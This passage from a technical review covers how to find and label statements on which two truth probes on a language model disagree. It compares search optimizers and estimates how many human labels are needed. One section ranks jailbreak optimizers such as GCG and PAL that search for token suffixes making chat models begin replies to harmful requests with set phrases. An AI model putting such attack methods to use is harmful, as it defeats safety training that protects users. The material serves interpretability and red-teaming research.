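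Filtering is therefore enough when the pilot already contains disagreements above the margin, or when its scores suggest that a somewhat larger scan would find them. It also suits comparisons of many probes on one model. Search is worth the extra compute for one or a few highly correlated pairs of probes when good collections of statements contain no confident disagreement. The two methods also work well together, since a search can start from the statements with the highest $\min(a,-b)$ in the scan. Templates need less compute than either method. Scoring the 1,000 fruit sentences from the earlier example takes about 1% of the compute of an EPO run.

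### Which optimizer makes the best use of a budget?

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimizers with a cap of $3\times10^{17}$ operations per run, about 12 times as many as the EPO run above used. Each optimizer searched for a 20-token suffix that would make a chat model begin its reply to a harmful request with a given phrase. They ran each optimizer 45 times on each of four models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. They ranked the optimizers on every run by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks.

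| Optimizer | Mean rank out of 14 | Candidates per round | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | about 3 | 128 | yes |
| MAC | about 3.5 | 256 | yes |
| GCG | about 4.5 | 512 | yes |
| RAL | about 5 | 32 | no |

PAL and MAC are variants of GCG. PAL slightly changes how the search samples candidates, and MAC combines each gradient with those from earlier rounds. RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. Two mean ranks differ significantly if they are at least 1.48 apart. By this threshold, PAL was significantly better than GCG, but MAC was not. The difference between GCG and RAL was not significant.

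A round of GCG takes as much compute as 515 forward passes, compared with 32 for RAL, so RAL gets about 16 times as many rounds for the same compute. Their tie therefore doesn't show that gradients are useless. PAL gets about four times as many rounds as GCG, which may explain part of its lead. It can't explain all of it, because PAL also beat RAL, which gets far more rounds. Still, RAL's result fits Cardoso and colleagues' finding that the gradient ranks individual tokens poorly. It also makes RAL a useful baseline for truth probes, especially when the GPU has too little memory for backward passes.

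The continuous methods GBDA and PEZ did worse than most of the token searches. The beam-search methods did too, although some stopped after using less than a tenth of the budget. HotFlip, which relies on the gradient without testing candidates exactly, was significantly worse than every other method.

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The task was to find 30 tokens that, when added to a passage, would move its vector towards those of a set of search queries. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the first, and PAL, MAC and GCG again took the top three places. The embedding objective is more like a linear probe's score than the chat-model objective is, because it measures how closely a text's vector aligns with a fixed direction.

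Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison didn't include truth probes, EPO or ADAPT. None of its tasks involved separating two highly correlated scores, and its ranking didn't account for fluency. The ranking may also depend on the budget. On the chat models, the ranking at $3\times10^{16}$ operations had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking at the full budget, but at $10^{16}$ the correlation was only 0.58. An EPO run with Thompson and colleagues' settings uses between $10^{16}$ and $3\times10^{16}$ operations, so for searches of that size it is worth trying PAL, GCG and RAL on the actual probes before choosing one.

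## What a human label on a found statement tells us

Suppose a search returns "Botanists classify the banana as a berry", which probe A scores as true and probe B as false. A labeler looks it up and marks it true, so A was right about this statement and B was wrong. The researcher wants a broader conclusion, that A tracks truth in general and B tracks something else. That conclusion needs three premises:

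1. One of the two probes tracks truth.
2. The statement is definitely true or false, and the labeler can find out which.
3. The probes behave on the found statement as they do on ordinary text, so a probe that tracks truth is probably right about it.

If all three premises hold, the label supports the probe that agrees with it. Most of the evidence on these premises comes from other classifiers and whole language models.

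### Asking for labels where classifiers disagree

The idea is older than modern language models. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky train several classifiers on the same labelled examples, look for an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative, and ask a teacher for its label. They then add the new example, retrain the classifiers and repeat. A yes-or-no label can supply at most one bit of information, and it supplies the full bit when it rules out half of the classifiers that fit the earlier labels.

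The simplest illustration in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) is a guessing game. A teacher has a hidden number between 0 and 1 and answers each guess by saying whether the number is higher or lower. Guessing the midpoint halves the remaining range every time. With random guesses, once the range has shrunk to 1% of its original width, 99% of guesses land outside it and add no information. The paper shows that for a committee of two, the error falls exponentially with the number of queries as long as the information gained per query stays above some positive amount.

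Finding these queries by filtering random inputs gets slower as the committee improves. Seung and colleagues note that the search time is inversely proportional to the error rate, and suggest that constructing queries directly may be better. Their examples use numbers or vectors, which the teacher can always label, but a constructed text may not be a statement at all.

Their theory also assumes that some classifier in the family matches the teacher on every input. For two fixed probes, this would mean that the truth probe is never wrong, so one label on a statement where they disagree would identify it. Burns's hope that a few bits could single out truth is close to this ideal case.

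*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) applies the idea to neural networks that can fit their training data in more than one way. In the paper's example, the training photos always show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could score perfectly by recognizing either the animals or the backgrounds. The paper's method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads that must all fit the labelled data. It also penalizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabelled data, which pushes those predictions towards statistical independence. Rewarding opposite answers would be a mistake, because a head that always contradicts another relies on the same features.

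DivDis then ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, gets labels for the top few, and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. A single labelled photo of a cow in the desert could be enough. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default to choose between two heads, but sometimes one was enough. When a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

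These labels came from a pool of real data, which makes them easier to interpret than labels on optimized text. Where two probes agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the statements on which they disagree:

$$\text{accuracy}_A-\text{accuracy}_B=q\,(2p-1)$$

Here $q$ is the share of statements on which the probes disagree, and $p$ is the share of those on which A is right. Labels on a random sample of the disagreements in a corpus therefore show which probe is more accurate on that corpus, with no assumption about unusual text. The statements an optimizer finds aren't a random sample, so labels on them can't support this conclusion without the premise about how the probes behave.

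### How many labels it takes

Suppose exactly one of the probes tracks truth, and that probe is right on a fraction $p$ of the disagreements. A label that agrees with A then multiplies the odds in A's favour by $p/(1-p)$, and a label that agrees with B divides them by the same factor. Averaged over both outcomes, the log odds for the truth probe grow by $(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ per label. Starting from even odds, the number of labels needed to reach 99:1 is about

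$$n\approx\frac{\ln 99}{(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Truth probe is right on | Change in odds per label | Labels needed for 99:1 | Information in one label, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of disagreements | 9 | 3 | 0.53 bits |
| 75% | 3 | 8 | 0.19 bits |
| 60% | 1.5 | 57 | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 1 | no number is enough | 0 |

The counts are slightly too low because each label changes the odds by a fixed factor. At 90% accuracy, a lead of two labels gives odds of only 81:1, so the researcher needs a lead of three, which takes about 4 labels on average. At 60% accuracy, the researcher needs a lead of 12, which takes about 59 labels on average.

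The formula also assumes that the labels are independent. The labels on twenty variations of "Bananas are berries" would probably all favour the same probe for the same reason, so together they provide little more evidence than one label. Labels on statements from separate searches on different subjects are closer to independent.

### When neither probe tracks truth

When two probes disagree about a statement that is either true or false, one of them must be right. A human label will therefore favour one probe even if neither detects truth, for example if A detects formality and B detects political stance. Image classifiers with more than two classes can both be wrong. In *Controversial stimuli*, one model might classify an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, but people could rate every digit as absent, which counted against both models. A label can count against both truth probes only if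 the labeler can mark a text as "not a claim", and such texts don't help to choose between the probes.

A researcher can add a third hypothesis, that neither probe is a truth probe and each label is a coin flip. Three labels in a row for A are 729 times as likely if A is a truth probe with $p=0.9$ as if B is, but only about 6 times as likely as under the coin-flip hypothesis. Reaching 99:1 against the coin-flip hypothesis takes about 12 labels at $p=0.9$ and about 230 at $p=0.6$.

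Even a clear win doesn't prove that A tracks truth, because a flawed probe can win if its output correlates with truth better than the other probe's. The sycophancy and political-stance experiments described earlier show that probes trained without labels, or with labels only on easy tasks, often follow a feature other than truth. Canavan and colleagues also found that CCS probes and probes based on principal components did significantly worse when every claim in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced. Two probes trained on the same one-sided set could both fail for this reason.

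It helps to score every available probe on the labelled statements, including probes not used in the search. If a third probe does better than both A and B, neither of them was the best candidate. A separate test on ordinary statements can show whether the highest-scoring probe is accurate at all.

### A labeler who shares the common belief

If B tracks common belief, a labeler who relies on memory may repeat B's mistakes. Suppose A is right on 90% of the disagreements. On that 90%, the labeler follows the mistaken belief with probability $e$. On the other 10%, the common belief is correct, so we can assume the labeler is right. Across all the disagreements, the labeler then agrees with A with probability $0.9(1-e)$.

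With $e=0.1$, that probability is 0.81, and the number of labels needed for 99:1 rises from about 3 to 5. With $e=0.4$, the probability is 0.54, and the number is about 360. Once $e$ exceeds 0.44, most labels favour B, and collecting more strengthens the wrong conclusion. A majority vote among labelers doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Requiring a source for each label and hiding the probes' scores from the labeler are better safeguards.

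The argument from human labels applies only to statements that someone can check. Canavan and colleagues point out that label-free methods are most useful where correct labels are unavailable, and that their failures there may go unnoticed. Even if human labels show that one probe is more accurate on botany statements, that probe could still fail on a question beyond human expertise.

### When the search finds the good probe's mistakes

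The premise that the probes behave normally on found text is the weakest of the three. On ordinary statements, $p$ depends on how often each probe is wrong alone. If only A is wrong on 1 statement in 1,000 and only B is wrong on 9 in 1,000, then A is right on 90% of the disagreements. But the objective rewards an error by A as much as an error by B. If the optimizer can find texts that A misclassifies as easily as texts that B misclassifies, $p$ falls towards 50%, even though A is much more reliable on ordinary text.

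Results from Haller and colleagues make such a fall plausible. They tested simple statements and exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic and professional subjects. As the wording became less like ordinary text, the AUROC of their non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell about four times as steeply for MMLU as for the simple statements. It also fell on the questions that the model answered correctly. A probe can therefore misjudge an unusually worded statement even when the model can answer the underlying question. These probes were retrained, and a probe trained only on ordinary text would presumably do no better.

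In *Controversial stimuli*, images optimized to make two ordinary digit classifiers disagree were usually meaningless to people, so both classifiers were wrong about them. Over the whole set of optimized images, a classifier that models what each digit looks like predicted people's judgements best. It predicted judgements of natural digits less well than the ordinary classifiers did, so the best predictor on optimized inputs isn't guaranteed to be the best on natural ones.

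A researcher who overestimates $p$ will stop too early. Suppose they assume 90% and stop when one probe leads by three labels, which they take to mean odds of 729:1 in its favor. They will pick the wrong probe 23% of the time if the true figure is 60%, and 77% of the time if the search has lowered it to 40%.

### People as judges between language models

The closest experiment to the one proposed here compared whole language models instead of probes. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023) changed sentences until two models disagreed about which sentence was more probable, then asked people to choose. They compared nine models: two that count short word sequences (2-gram and 3-gram), two recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM), and five transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2).

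Each search started from a natural eight-word sentence $n$ and assigned one model to reject the new sentence and the other to accept it. It looked for

$$s^*=\arg\min_s\,\log p(s\mid m_{\text{reject}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\log p(s\mid m_{\text{accept}})\ge\log p(n\mid m_{\text{accept}})$$

The sentence became as improbable as possible for one model without becoming less probable for the other. The equivalent for two truth probes would be to start from a true statement and lower $b$ while keeping $a$ at or above its starting value.

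The program replaced one word at a time without using gradients, choosing from 29,157 words, and stopped after eight failed attempts in a row. For the fastest models, it scored every possible replacement. For the others, it used the models' word predictions to decide which replacements to try. A second run started from the same sentence with the models' roles swapped. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the program produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" when GPT-2 had to reject the result and ELECTRA had to accept it, and "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling" when the roles were swapped.

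Golan and colleagues ran 100 starting sentences for each of the 36 pairs of models and kept 10 per pair, choosing those with the strongest disagreement across a range of starting probabilities. They showed the sentences to 100 native English speakers in ten groups of ten, and each group saw different sentences. In each trial, a participant chose which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing, and rated their confidence. Control trials paired a sentence with a scrambled copy of itself, and the researchers replaced 21 people who failed more than one of the 12 controls.

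| Sentences in each pair | How well the models predicted people's choices |
|---|---|
| Two random natural sentences | No significant differences among the nine models |
| Two natural sentences that divide the models | GPT-2 and RoBERTa were best, 2-gram was worst |
| Two synthetic sentences | The gaps were larger, with RNN, 3-gram and 2-gram far below 50% |
| A natural sentence and a synthetic version of it | Every model was below 50% on the pairs where it was the accepting model |

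Random sentences were uninformative because the models mostly agreed on them. In the preprint of the same study, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) report an average agreement of 84.5% between models. Selecting pairs from 231,725 Reddit sentences was enough to reveal many differences, which supports trying a corpus scan first. The synthetic pairs separated the models further and exposed failures in the best one, GPT-2. It gave a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence.

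The comparison of natural and synthetic sentences shows that a search can find sentences whose human labels favor the worse model. In one condition, GPT-2 had to rate the synthetic sentence as highly as the natural one, while the 2-gram model had to rate it lower. The search could therefore keep any damage that didn't lower GPT-2's rating. People chose the synthetic sentence in only 22 of 100 pairs, so the 2-gram model was right 78% of the time in this condition, although GPT-2 was the best of the nine models over the whole experiment. When people compared two synthetic sentences, one from this condition and one made with the models' roles swapped, their choices matched GPT-2's ratings more often than those of any rival.

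Human judgements are easier to interpret in this experiment, which concerns sentence probability, than they would be for truth. Golan and colleagues wanted to know which model best predicts human judgements, so the participants' choices were the standard by definition. A human judgement about truth is only evidence, and it can be wrong. The instructions also asked which sentence people were likely to encounter, which is closer to what probe B measures. Participants would probably choose "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" over a less familiar but true sentence. People can also say which of two ungrammatical sentences is less likely to occur, but they can't say whether "One of my boyfriend have been like this" is true.

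Rakocevic (2021), in *Synthesizing controversial sentences for testing the brain-predictivity of language models*, built a similar tool for comparing language models as predictors of brain activity, and found that different pools of candidate words led to different kinds of sentences. A search on truth probes could use nouns from reference books as candidates to make its results easier to check.

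### Getting reliable evidence from the labels

Researchers can respond to these problems by labeling natural disagreements as well as searched ones and reporting the two sets separately. The natural set measures which probe is more accurate on ordinary statements, while the searched set can reveal errors that a corpus doesn't contain. If A is more accurate on both, the case for it is much stronger. If A is more accurate only on the natural set, it may still be the better probe for ordinary use but be easy to fool. When a corpus has no confident disagreements, researchers can lower the margin and label the strongest disagreements it has, although these reveal less about what the probes track.

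Searching in both directions matters because false statements are easier to write than true ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidate statements are true and the rest are false. In each group, only probe A is wrong on 1% of the statements, and only probe B is wrong on 9%.

| Verdicts | A is right | B is right | Share on which A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "true", B "false" | 90 truths | 90 falsehoods | 50% |
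| A "false", B "true" | 810 falsehoods | 10 truths | 99% |

A is right on 90% of all 1,000 disagreements. Among only the statements that A scores as true and B as false, each probe is right half the time. In a sample with equal numbers from each direction, A would be right on 74%. Someone who knows the proportion of true statements can compare the probes better by weighting the labels. If the probes' error rates could be either these or the reverse, a "true" label in the upper row favours A by about 41:1, while a "false" label there favours B by only about 2:1.

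The researcher should measure $p$ wherever possible. Templates make this easy, because a table of botanical facts can label every sentence of the form "In botany, the ___ is a berry". The researcher can then group the disagreements by margin and count how often each probe is right in each group. If A is right on 90% of the weak disagreements but only 60% of the strongest, an extreme score from either probe is probably a sign of error, and a lower margin would give more useful labels.

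Another way to measure $p$ is to run the full search on a pair of probes whose targets are known. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. In these models, one probe could learn the correct sums and the other Bob's answers. A program can label any well-formed sum the search produces. If the truth probe is right on 45 of 50 labeled sums, the estimate of $p$ is 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.04. This estimate from arithmetic may not apply to botany.

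The researcher can allow for that uncertainty by averaging over the plausible values of $p$. If 90% and 60% seem equally likely, three labels in a row for A give odds of about 15:1, compared with 729:1 if $p$ is known to be 90%.
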